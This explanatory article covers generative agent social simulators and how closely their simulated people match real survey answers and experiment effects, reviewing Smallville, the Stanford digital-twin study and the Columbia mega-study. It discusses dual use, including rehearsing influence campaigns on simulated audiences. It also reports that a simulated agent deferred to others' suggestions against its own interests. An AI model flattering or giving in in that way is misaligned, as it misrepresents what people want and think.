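# Dual use of high-fidelity generative agent social simulators

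## What generative agent social simulators are and how they work

A generative agent social simulator is a computer program that places many characters in an artificial town, market or social network and records their interactions. Each character is a generative agent, meaning that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces its behaviour. The model receives a description of the character, some of the character's memories and an account of what the character can currently see, and it returns text stating what the character does next.

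Researchers use these programs to study questions that would be slow, costly or unethical to test on real people, such as how a rumour spreads or how a group settles on a rule. Companies use them to guess how customers will respond to a product. Someone who wanted to mislead a population could also use them to practise doing so beforehand.

### Agents that follow rules

Researchers were simulating societies with agent-based models before language models existed. The idea dates from the late 1940s, and it became common in the social sciences in the 1990s, once computing was cheap enough. The modeller writes a rule for each agent, runs the program and watches for patterns that no single rule specifies. The standard example is Thomas Schelling's segregation model, published in 1971. Two groups occupy the squares of a grid, and an agent moves to an empty square whenever too few of its neighbours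 belong to its own group. Even a mild preference for one's own group can leave the grid sharply segregated. Later agent-based models covered migration, combat and the spread of disease, and some informed governments' responses to Covid-19.

Anyone can read and change the rules of such a model, which is a large advantage, but an agent can do only what its rule covers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *OASIS* that rules built on measurable thresholds miss how behaviour shifts with context. The problem is worse for the study of persuasion, because a rule-based agent cannot read. A modeller can enter "saw the message" as a number and decide how far it moves an opinion, but the wording of the message has no effect, so the model cannot help a campaigner compare two slogans.

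### The town of Smallville

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, put a language model where the rules had been. They built Smallville, a small town in the style of the video game The Sims, with houses, a café, a pharmacy and a college, and gave it 25 inhabitants. For each inhabitant they wrote one paragraph. John Lin's makes him a pharmacist who likes helping people, with a wife who teaches at a college, a son who studies music, and neighbours he knows more or less well. The program cuts the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as one of John's first memories. The simulation covered two days of game time, took several days to run on the model that then powered ChatGPT, and cost thousands of dollars. (Verbs like "remember" and "decide" are shorthand here, as Park and colleagues caution in a footnote. They do not imply that anyone is at home.)

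Time in Smallville moves in steps, and at each step every agent goes through a loop.

An agent starts by observing its surroundings. A server tracks where everyone and everything is and sends each agent whatever lies within a set visual range. Language models work on text, so the program turns this information into plain sentences, such as "the refrigerator is empty", and adds them with a time stamp to the agent's memory stream, a running log of what the agent has perceived, planned and concluded. Each agent has its own partial map of the town. If a room changes while the agent is away, its map stays out of date until it returns to that room.

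The log soon grows too long to fit into the model's input, and most of it has no bearing on the moment anyway. The next step is therefore retrieval. The program scores every memory and passes on the highest scorers that fit:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The program rescales each term to run from 0 to 1. It multiplies recency by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory, so a memory not retrieved for a week keeps about 43% of its raw recency value. Importance is a score from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the program first stores the memory. For example, cleaning a room gets 2 and asking a crush on a date gets 8. For relevance, the program converts the memory and the current situation into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures the angle between them. The formula also has a weight for each term. Park and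 colleagues set all the weights to 1 as a practical choice, not as an estimate of how people recall things.

An agent reflects when the importance scores of its recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. The program shows the model the agent's last 100 memories and asks for three broad questions that those memories could answer. It retrieves memories for each question and asks the model to draw conclusions, citing the memories that support them. The conclusions go into the log as new memories, and later reflections can build on them. For example, when a user asks Klaus Mueller, a student, which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, and his log holds only raw observations, he picks the dormitory neighbour he passes most often. He picks another student, Maria, once the log also holds the conclusion that they both care deeply about research.

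Planning keeps an agent's behavior coherent over hours. Without a plan, the model had Klaus eat lunch at noon, half past twelve and one, since each meal was plausible on its own. The program therefore prompts the model to outline the day in five to eight blocks, split these into hours, and then split the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. At each time step, the program also gives the model the newest observations and uses it to determine whether the agent should continue with the plan or react. If John sees his son walking in the garden, the model may output that John should ask him about his music composition. The program then rewrites John's plan from that minute on and generates the conversation line by line, using each one's memories of the other.

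In the last step, the agent outputs a sentence describing its action, for instance that Isabella is making espresso for a customer. The model chooses a suitable building, then a room, then an object, and ordinary game code walks the character there. The program then prompts the model for the object's new state, and the coffee machine changes from "off" to "brewing coffee". The server sends the new state of the world to every character in range, and the loop starts again.

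Later designers have altered parts of this loop. *The Energy Society* (2026) cites work by Dai and colleagues in which a simple log of past actions, rather than a full memory stream, was enough to produce rich social dynamics in simpler settings. The bigger change is in how the simulator determines what happens in the world. In Smallville, the language model helped determine this. In the platform that *Bias Cascade* (2026) describes, the model can only propose an action, and a rule engine in conventional code checks the proposal and works out payments, message deliveries and changes to the network. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) treats this step as a separate component, action resolution, and models the layer between agent and environment on the "game master" of Concordia, another simulation framework. The separation makes results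 easier to interpret because it shows which outcomes came from the agents and which from the rules of the world.

### What the town showed

In the best-known result, news of a party spread among 25 agents through conversation. At the start, only Isabella Rodriguez, who runs the café, had a memory of intending to hold a Valentine's Day party, and only Sam Moore had one of intending to run for mayor. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. Park and colleagues traced each case to a conversation in the agent's log. The share of possible pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 17% to 74%. Of the 12 agents who had heard about Isabella's party, five attended, three said they were busy, and four had expressed interest but made no plan to go.

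In the formal test, a hundred people watched replays of an agent's life and ranked several sets of interview answers from most to least believable. On a rating scale similar to the one used in chess, the full architecture scored 29.9, human workers who answered in character scored 23.0, and a version without memory, reflection or planning scored 21.2. This is a strong result about role-play, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because there is no real John Lin to compare with the simulated one.

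The agents also made errors. One described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *The Wealth of Nations*. Isabella rarely refused a suggestion for her party, even when it didn't suit her, and she gradually took on other agents' interests. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains chatbots to be polite and helpful, made her so agreeable. A population of such agents would poorly represent an electorate. Li and Tao (2026) object more generally, in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, that builders tune and check these systems for staying in character, but an agent can produce a convincing transcript even when the process behind its decisions is wrong.

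### Giving an agent an identity

We can learn about real people from a simulator only if its agents resemble them. The easiest method is to give the model a persona, which is a description in the prompt of the kind of person it should play. The description is often a list of demographic facts such as age, sex, race, region and party, and the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training text. Li and Tao see several weaknesses in this method. Many different people fit the same short description, the model tends to fill the gaps with stereotypes, and rewording or reordering the description can change how the agent behaves.

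A digital twin is an agent modeled on one real person. The term comes from engineering, where it means a virtual counterpart of a physical system, and *TwinVoice* (2025) describes its extension to agents that capture an individual's preferences, personality and way of speaking. (*TeleTwin* (2026) uses the term in a sense closer to the original, for a replica of discussion on Telegram.) In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins from interviews and surveys and compared them with the people they represent. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues, and they also filled in long surveys. To build a twin, the program puts the interview transcript (about 6,500 words on average), the survey answers, or both into the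 prompt and instructs the model to imitate that person. The prompt does not include the questions used for testing.

Unlike both of these methods, fine-tuning changes the model's internal parameters by continuing its training on human data. The data can be social media posts or survey answers. In one branch of the interview study, the researchers trained an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and modify) on some participants' survey answers and tested it on other participants. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models imitate a user's comments well from as few as five to ten examples of that user's writing. The paper itself raises a concern about this finding, since ten public posts can be scraped without the cooperation that a two-hour interview requires.

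### From a town to a network

In Smallville, news spreads when two characters meet. A simulator of a social media platform has to reproduce both the connections between users and the software that chooses what each user sees, because news spreads through both.

A social media simulator adds a follower graph, which records who follows whom. If Ben follows Anna, Anna's posts can appear in Ben's feed. The feed is the short list of posts an agent sees when the simulator activates it, replacing Smallville's visual range. A recommendation rule chooses the posts. For a simulated X, the rule might mix popular posts from accounts the agent follows with posts by strangers that match the agent's interests. Reddit's published ranking rule, which OASIS copies, adds the logarithm of a post's net upvotes to a term for its age, so a post 12.5 hours newer ranks level with one that has ten times its net upvotes.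 The agent reads its feed and picks an action from a fixed menu (like, repost, comment, follow, do nothing), and the action changes what other agents see later.

These parts can matter more than the agents. Li and Tao argue that the same population can behave quite differently as a group under a different recommendation algorithm or moderation policy, even if nobody's preferences have changed. A simulator with very accurate agents but an inaccurate feed could therefore still mispredict how a story spreads.

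### Four senses of fidelity

"How accurate is it?" has at least four answers, and a simulator can do well on one and badly on another.

Individual fidelity is how closely an agent's answers match those of the particular person it represents. In the interview study, twins built from both interviews and surveys gave the same answer as their human counterparts on 72.8% of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. When the participants repeated the questionnaire two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the normalised accuracy, which is about 0.92 here.

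Population fidelity is how closely the average and spread of a simulated group's answers match those of the real group. Suppose half a town strongly favours a new road and half strongly opposes it. If everyone in the simulated town is neutral, the average is right but the spread is wrong, and a council that relied on the simulation would be unprepared for the strong disagreement at a public meeting.

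A simulator has effect fidelity if it correctly predicts the change that a message or other treatment causes in real people. Suppose a leaflet raises the share of parents willing to vaccinate from 60% to 64%. A simulator that predicts a rise from 75% to 79% overestimates the share but correctly predicts the four-point increase, which is what someone choosing between leaflets needs to know.

Collective fidelity is how closely the interaction of many agents reproduces the dynamics of a real group or network. A simulation can match the number of accounts a real rumour reached without matching how it spread. For example, the real rumour might have reached 500 accounts through long chains of reposts, while the simulated one reached 500 because one celebrity posted it.

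Evidence that a simulator is accurate in one of these ways does not show that it is accurate in the others. It can predict an average correctly while getting individuals wrong, because the errors can cancel out. An agent that reproduces someone's opinions may still respond to an argument differently than that person would. Accurate predictions about isolated readers are weak evidence that a simulator can predict a network in which readers see each other's reactions.

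### Agents that stand for people and agents that stand for AI systems

All four definitions assume that the agents represent human beings, but some simulators have another purpose. AI systems now shop, negotiate and post on behalf of their users, and they increasingly deal with each other. Li and Tao mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only, where tens of thousands of them have reportedly produced governance structures, token economies and a religion. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that populations like this deserve study in their own right, not as imitations of human society. They would reserve the word "society" for a large population of autonomous agents that pursue their own objectives under shared rules, and they think no existing system fully qualifies. In their view, Smallville falls short because it was small and its inhabitants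 shared cooperative goals.

The two purposes call for different evidence. If the agents stand for people, the test is how well their behavior matches human data. If they stand for AI systems, human data is mostly irrelevant, and the test is whether the simulation's models, tools, incentives and rules resemble those in actual use. For example, Isabella's inability to say no is an error in a model of a human town, but it may be the finding in a study of how AI assistants treat one another.

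The software can be identical in both cases, so the two readings are easy to confuse. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), a study of how extremist agents sway a simulated population, warns against taking its results as direct evidence about human societies. It also acknowledges that similar methods could help someone refine extremist prompts or find the best places in a network to inject them.

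### Dual use

That concession is an instance of dual use, in which one capability of a technology serves both beneficial and harmful ends. Luo, Arora and Guirado give two examples in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026). A simulation of the crowd at a large event can reveal weak points in an evacuation plan, or show an attacker where to cause the most harm. A simulation of immigrant communities can help a government design better services for them, or find the most effective way to deport them. Both uses in each example rely on the same model, but Luo, Arora and Guirado argue that they differ in the power relation between the institution that runs the simulation and the people in it.

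The harmful use of most concern here is the influence campaign, a coordinated and usually covert effort to change what a population believes or does. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats such a campaign as a process that runs from planning through exposure to adaptation. A campaigner could rehearse it by running several versions on a simulated audience, a set of generative agents used to estimate how real people would react, and then use the most successful version on the public. How worrying this is depends on uplift, which is what a tool enables an actor to do beyond what they could do without it. An organisation that already runs polls and tests its advertisements on live audiences may gain little, while a small group with no such means might gain more.

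Park and colleagues listed tailored persuasion among the risks in their 2023 paper. They were somewhat reassured by the labour involved, since their architecture had taken them roughly a year to build. That is less reassuring now that others can build on published simulators, as IO Factory does with OASIS.

The central difficulty is that accurate predictions about people help manipulators as well as planners. A health agency wants to know which leaflet will reassure hesitant parents, and a manipulator wants to know which rumour will frighten them. Both need to predict how particular people will respond to particular words, so any improvement in effect fidelity helps both. A less accurate simulator is not automatically safer. Luo and colleagues count error as a danger alongside misuse, because a health agency that trusts a wrong prediction can hurt the people it set out to help.

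## How closely simulated people match real individuals and populations

The often-quoted figure of 85% for simulated people comes from the first version of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, a Stanford study of 1,052 Americans published in 2024. The study's interview-based digital twins, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, matched their human counterparts on 68.85% of questions from the General Social Survey. The participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time when they retook the survey two weeks later. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives a normalised accuracy of 0.85, which is easy to misread as the share of questions that a twin answers as the real person would.

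Dividing by participants' own consistency is reasonable because people misread questions, change their minds and pick almost at random when they have no firm view. It would be unfair to mark a twin down for missing an answer that the person wouldn't repeat. But the ratio doesn't show how high a score is possible without knowing anything about the person. In the latest version of the study, Park and colleagues report that giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question scores 59.3%, against 35% for random guessing. Dividing 59.3% by the participants' own consistency in that version (79.5%) gives about 0.75, so the useful part of the scale runs from roughly 0.75 to 1.

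### What the revisions changed

Some survey questions nearly duplicated interview questions. Both asked, for example, whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year, so a twin could answer correctly just by finding the answer in its prompt. Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions with a language model, checked the suspicious ones by hand, and dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions. On the remaining 150, the GPT-4o twins had a normalised accuracy of 0.83 when given interviews, 0.82 when given the participants' other survey answers, and 0.86 when given both. The abstract of an earlier revision reports 0.74 for agents given only demographic facts, while the newest version reports 0.71 for the same model.

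In the newest version, from November 2026, Park and colleagues also reran everything on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the share of the 150 questions on which each kind of agent matched the person it simulated, with normalised accuracy in brackets.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
| Short self-description | 56.2% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.76) |
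| Other survey answers | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
| Interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

The newer model scored about four points higher in every row, so the benefit of richer data stayed about the same. Demographic personas, which many simulators use, performed poorly. On GPT-4o they scored below 59.3%, the score from giving everyone the most common answer, and on Opus 5.5 they scored one point above it.

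The participants also took a personality test and played five games for real money, including one in which a participant receives $5 and decides how much to give to a stranger. The twins with both interview and survey data did well on personality. The correlation between a twin's five trait scores and the person's was 0.86 on average, compared with 0.95 when the person retook the test. For the games, Park and colleagues put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average error. It was 0.29 for these twins, 0.27 for agents with only demographic facts, and 0.28 when predicting the average choice for everybody. A two-hour interview and a long survey apparently add almost nothing that helps a model predict how someone will play.

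One reason to want an independent test is that three of the study's authors co-founded Simile, which develops AI simulations of human behaviour, a fourth holds equity in it, and a fifth co-founded another simulation company. They designed the study and collected the data before either company existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

### The Columbia mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), most of them at Columbia University, ran such a test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They objected that the Stanford data weren't public. They also wanted new questions, because both earlier tests of digital twins relied on well-known surveys and experiments that may have been in a model's training text.

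Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions about their demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. Researchers invited these people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as whether a participant would share a certain article or apply for a certain job. Each participant's simulated twin answered the same questions, with the person's full record, about 128,000 characters, in its prompt.

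Peng and colleagues scored each twin's accuracy by how close its answer was to that of the person it simulated. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, so it scores 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which is high only if people with higher answers tend to have twins with higher answers.

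| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Simulations based on 500 answers about a person were 0.002 more accurate than those based on 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. The answers improved correlation more, but it was still low at 0.197, which Peng and colleagues liken to the correlation between height and intelligence.

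### How 85% and 0.20 can both be true

Part of the conflict comes only from how the measures are calculated. Suppose that Anna and Ben rate three statements from 1 to 7. Almost everyone agrees with the first, people are split on the second, and almost everyone rejects the third. Anna answers 7, 4, 1 and Ben answers 5, 4, 3. Both are given the same twin, which produces the typical answers 6, 4, 2. Its accuracy by the Columbia measure is 0.89. Its correlation with each person's answers across the three questions is a perfect 1.0, because it ranks the statements in the right order. But it can't show which of the two agrees more with any one statement, because it gives the same answers for both.

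Park and colleagues calculated their personality and game correlations across questions for each person, while the Columbia figure of 0.197 was calculated across people for each question. Correlations within a person give credit for typical answers, as does accuracy on survey questions, whether or not it is normalised. The newest Stanford appendix reports both kinds of correlation for the same study. For twins built from interviews, the personality correlation is 0.83 within each person and 0.56 across people, and the game correlation is 0.48 within each person and 0.11 across people. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found the same pattern with other models on the Twin-2K-500 data. Correlations within a person were medium to large, while most of those across people were below 0.30.

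This only partly resolves the conflict. On General Social Survey questions with ordered answers, the best Stanford twins reach a correlation of 0.64 across people, compared with 0.76 for the participants' own retest. This type of correlation is designed for coarse answer scales and tends to come out higher than the ordinary type, but 0.64 is still far above 0.20.

The most likely explanation for the rest of the gap between the Stanford and Columbia results is that the Stanford twins' prompts contained information closer to what they had to predict. A Stanford twin built from survey answers has every answer except the ones it must predict. When it predicts someone's view of sex before marriage, it may have that person's view of sex between teenagers. Park and colleagues also had a model read the interview transcripts of 200 participants. The transcripts stated the answer to about 10% of a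 person's survey questions, and stated or implied it for 41%. For the games, the model found any basis for a guess in only 5.5% of cases. The Stanford twins' correlations on the games appear similar to Columbia's, or worse. Differences between the models used explain less of the gap, because newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better on the Columbia questions.

### Five distortions

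Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the errors and named five. Park and colleagues tested their own agents for all five in the latest revision of their paper.

The first is insufficient individuation, which means that twins differ from each other less than people do. The most extreme cases in the Stanford data are agents given only demographic facts. All 1,052 gave the same answer when asked how happy they were, and they all agreed about spending on roads. To measure this, Park and colleagues compared the agents' answers with those the model gave when it had no information about anybody. The demographic agents matched this blank version 75% of the time and the person they simulated 61% of the time. Agents given interviews and surveys matched the blank version 64% of the time and the person they simulated 73% of the time.

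An agent stereotypes a person when it answers as the person's group would. One Stanford participant was a Republican who supported his party on immigration but favoured abortion rights and legal marijuana. An agent that stereotyped him would give the standard Republican view on all three issues. Agents built from short self-descriptions often did this, agreeing with a purely demographic prediction 75% of the time and with the person 60% of the time. Agents built from interviews and surveys agreed with the person more often than with the demographic prediction, but only by 3.6 percentage points. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argued in 2025 that language models standing in for human participants can make members of an identity group look more alike than they are.

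Representation bias means that the agents are more accurate for some groups than for others. Among agents given demographic facts, the gap between the best and worst predicted levels of education was 6.9 points, and people who hadn't finished high school were predicted least accurately. They were also among the least consistent when they retook the survey, which may explain some of the gap. Using interviews and surveys together cut the education gap to 2.7 points but widened the gap by religious attendance from 2.7 points to 3.9.

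Peng and colleagues use "ideological biases" to mean systematic leanings, such as a rosier view of people and of technology. Most of the Stanford agents had a rosier view of people. On an index from −1 to 1 of how trustworthy, fair and helpful people are, the participants averaged −0.16 and the twins built from surveys averaged +0.12. Park and colleagues found no excess confidence in science and almost no lean towards either political party.

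The last is hyper-rationality, meaning that twins' answers show more knowledge and better reasoning than those of the people they represent. Zhang and Ma give the example of a classic anchoring experiment, in which researchers mention a number and then ask how many African countries there are. The number pulls people's guesses towards it, but three of the models gave the right answer, 54, in at least 93% of cases. In a vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, because they feel worse about harm they cause by acting than about harm they allow. The twins of five models refused at rates of 0.2% to 9.4%. A health agency that relied on those twins would badly underestimate refusals.

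Richer data didn't help with hyper-rationality in the Stanford games, though I think "cautious default" describes some of the behavior better than "rational". In the trust game, a player can send money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. Partners returned enough that sending everything paid best, but the twins sent about half and real people sent 68%. The model also sent half when it had no information about anyone.

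### Whether richer personas help

The obvious remedy is to tell the model more about each person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested whether this works on four public datasets, including both of Columbia's. They split each answer into parts:

answer = average answer to the question + personal deviation

personal deviation = stable part + noise

If most people rate a policy 5 out of 7 and Anna rates it 7, her deviation is +2. Part of that deviation will remain if she answers again in a month, and the rest is unpredictable noise. A person's digital twin adds information to an ordinary opinion poll only if it predicts the part that remains.

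The Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, which let Ahn and colleagues estimate that about 61% of the variation in deviations was stable. Very little of this stable variation came from people who rate everything high or low. Most of it was specific to the question, as when somebody likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The language model recovered about 10% of this question-specific variation, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

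Richer personas improved predictions, from a very low base. On the Columbia questions, the model accounted for 0.1% of the variation in deviations with no persona, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. The 4.4% is a real signal, since it nearly vanished when Ahn and colleagues shuffled the predictions among participants. But in all four datasets, giving everyone the average human answer was 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100 more accurate than using the model. Ahn and colleagues call such models item-mean surrogates, because they mostly reproduce the average answer to each item. The comparison slightly favors the average, which is available only after other people have answered.

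The subject of the extra information seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma built twins to predict personality and found that a subset of personal data closely related to personality worked nearly as well as all the data they had. The Twin-2K-500 model's question-specific predictions accounted for 13.4% of the variation in deviations on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on 29 questions about other things, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a short conversation about a relevant subject may be more useful for prediction than a two-hour conversation about an unrelated one.

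### Training on human answers

Another approach is to fine-tune the model on what people said. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on some participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. It then matched 75.2% of the other participants' survey answers, compared with 69.0% before fine-tuning and 72.8% for the much larger Opus 5.5 without fine-tuning. The same training with only demographic facts reached 62.2%, so the model needed the personal data as well as the fine-tuning.

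Ahn and colleagues found the opposite for individuals. They examined a version of GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned on the participants' earlier answers. Its answers to the Columbia questions varied almost as much as real people's (93% of the human spread, up from 63%), but they did not match the individual participants more closely. The fine-tuned model recovered less than half as much of the question-specific signal as the original model. A second fine-tuned model, tested on Twin-2K-500, lost even more of that signal.

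A difference in set-up may explain the Columbia result. Qwen was trained on other people's answers to the test questions, while GPT-4.1 was trained on old questions and tested on new ones. Park and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can make a model worse at tasks outside its training data. In 2025, Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model fine-tuned more broadly, on people's choices across a large collection of psychology experiments. Predicting choices in experiments wouldn't by itself show that Centaur can predict what a particular person thinks about immigration, so Centaur needs the same tests as the twins.

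A language model may be unnecessary when people have already answered the target question. Park and colleagues trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method, on the survey data. With about 840 people's answers to each question, the trees scored 72.6%, level with the best Opus 5.5 twins. With 200 people's answers, they scored 69.8%, about the same as the interview twins. Unlike the trees, a language model can attempt a question nobody has answered yet.

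### Individuals and averages

A twin can be a fair guide to a person's views on subjects covered by that person's data. On political attitudes, the Stanford twins with interviews and surveys matched 71% of participants' answers, while the participants matched 78% of their own. When Park and colleagues asked the twins for probabilities instead of single answers, the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. A user could use these probabilities to set doubtful predictions aside. On unfamiliar subjects, or when money is at stake, the Columbia studies and the Stanford games give little reason to trust a twin about any one person.

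Simulations match population averages better than they match individuals, but the individual errors don't cancel out completely. The average answer of the Columbia twins was off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues estimate that asking ten real people would give roughly the same error. An estimate this rough could be a useful first guess on a question for which nobody has data, but it can't replace a poll.

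Existing polls can also be better than new simulations. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with the public 2022 General Social Survey. On a typical question, about 7% of the answers would have to change for the two sets to match. The figure was 11% for the best Opus 5.5 twins and 24% for agents with demographic facts.

To match a population, simulated answers must also vary as much as real ones, and a newer model can be worse at this. When the models had only demographic facts, GPT-4o's answers varied 94% as much as the participants' did and Opus 5.5's only 70% as much, even though Opus 5.5 was more accurate about individuals. Adding interviews and surveys raised Opus 5.5's figure to 87%. Simulated opinions also follow ideology too closely. The average correlation between political ideology and an attitude was 0.26 among real participants, 0.38 among the best twins and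 0.57 among the demographic agents. Someone who studied the demographic agents would see an electorate far more sorted by ideology than the real one, with few people such as Republicans who support abortion rights.

Simulated populations may also fail to reflect changing events. Zhang and Ma tested digital twins on survey data from the Covid-19 pandemic, varying the date and the news in the prompt. For three of the four models, accuracy hardly changed, even when the date was wrong or the events were invented. Such a simulator might describe stable opinions reasonably well but miss a sudden shift, when a forecast would be most valuable.

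## How well simulators predict the effect of a message

Someone choosing between two messages needs effect fidelity more than individual fidelity, because the goal is to find the message that moves more people. As with the vaccination leaflet earlier, a simulator can be wrong about people's starting opinions and still predict the change correctly. Even twins that match individuals as loosely as those in the Columbia mega-study by Peng and colleagues could identify the better leaflet, provided their average reaction to each leaflet matches people's.

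A simulator can also predict individuals well but get a message's effect wrong, because people's answers usually depend far more on who they are than on one message. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) scored models on how well they predicted who would get vaccinated, using the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what the person did. An intervention that raises vaccination by five percentage points changes this score by only about 0.002, so a model could ignore the intervention completely and still score almost as well.

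Some work on influence campaigns doesn't measure the effects of messages. In *Simulating Misinformation Vulnerabilities with Agent Personas*, Farr, Ng and colleagues (2025) asked eight personas, including a soldier, a retired person and a conspiracy believer, to judge 2,132 news headlines, then compared the answers with fact-checkers' labels and human readers' judgements. This shows whether a persona believes a headline, but not whether the headline changed any opinion. Six of the eight GPT-4 personas were better than the human readers at spotting false headlines, which suggests they are poor models of people who might fall for misinformation.

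### The test on 70 survey experiments

The best-known evidence on effect fidelity is a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. In a typical experiment, some participants read a text, others read a different text or none, and everyone answers the same questions. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of a sample of Americans under each condition, then subtracted one average from another to predict the effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as those of human forecasters.

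The correlation remained high for the studies that were neither published nor posted online when GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that it wasn't just due to the results being in that data. The final version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026 with a slightly different set of effects, found high correlations for open-weight models too.

The predicted effects were too large, by a factor of around two according to a commentary on the *Nature* version by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. The correlation doesn't show this error, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. Bickley also notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

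Campaigners mostly need a simulator to rank similar messages on one subject. This is harder than predicting whether a message has any effect or ranking experiments on different subjects, so a simulator may not help a campaigner even if its predictions correlate highly with the measured effects across 70 experiments.

### Predicting whether there is an effect

Simulations usually get the direction of a real effect right. Cui, Li and Zhou reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants (*Can AI replace human subjects?*). GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects and 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. *LLMs in the Lab* (2026) found that every model it tested got the direction of the human effects right, but the sizes varied by model, and Google's Gemini consistently overestimated them.

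Simulations are much less reliable when there is no effect to find. GPT-4 produced a statistically significant effect in 71.6% of cases where the original study had found none. Some of those studies may have been too small to detect a real effect, which would make GPT-4 look worse than it was. Even so, the simulations produced significant results almost as often when the human study had found no effect as when it had found one, so a campaigner who used them only to test whether a slogan works would usually get a positive result.

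Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, extended the test to groups. They used three foreign-policy experiments from 2022, which tested whether people take more risks when a choice is framed in terms of lives lost, whether they see a harmful incident as deliberate, and whether they think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. When GPT-4o agents answered alone, they gave the right verdict on all three. When they deliberated as equals or advised a leader, the effect was in the right direction in five of six comparisons. However, discussion hadn't significantly weakened the biases in the human groups, so a model that ignored the discussion entirely could have done as well. The experiments were public before GPT-4o came out, so they may have been in its training data.

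### Ranking experiments on different subjects

A good simulator should predict which experiments produce large effects and which produce almost none. In the Stanford interview study, the participants, and then their digital twins, took part in five published experiments. The table gives the effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two conditions' averages divided by the spread of answers within them. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The simulated effects come from Claude Opus 5.5.

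| Subject of the experiment | Real participants | Twins with interviews and surveys | Agents with demographic facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and judgements of harm | 0.41 | 0.81 | 2.52 |
| Unfairness and emotions | 0.37 | 2.71 | 5.61 |
| Intervening in other people's conflicts | 0.90 | 5.18 | 7.38 |
| Harming dehumanised people | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 1.62 | 32.37 |

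Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between the twins' effects and the participants', but with only five experiments the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99. The correlation falls to about 0.68 without the experiment on conflicts, which had by far the largest effect among both people and twins. Three of the other experiments had similar effects among people, between 0.33 and 0.41, and of these three, the twins showed the smallest effect in the one where people showed the largest. The differences between these effects among people are small enough to be chance, so this doesn't prove that the twins ranked the experiments wrongly, but the effects of two slogans often differ by as little.

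The twins exaggerated the four clear effects, by a factor of about two for intent and more than seven for unfairness. Because the factor varies, a user can't recover the true sizes by dividing every result by the same number, and one message can look stronger than another just because the simulator exaggerates its effect more.

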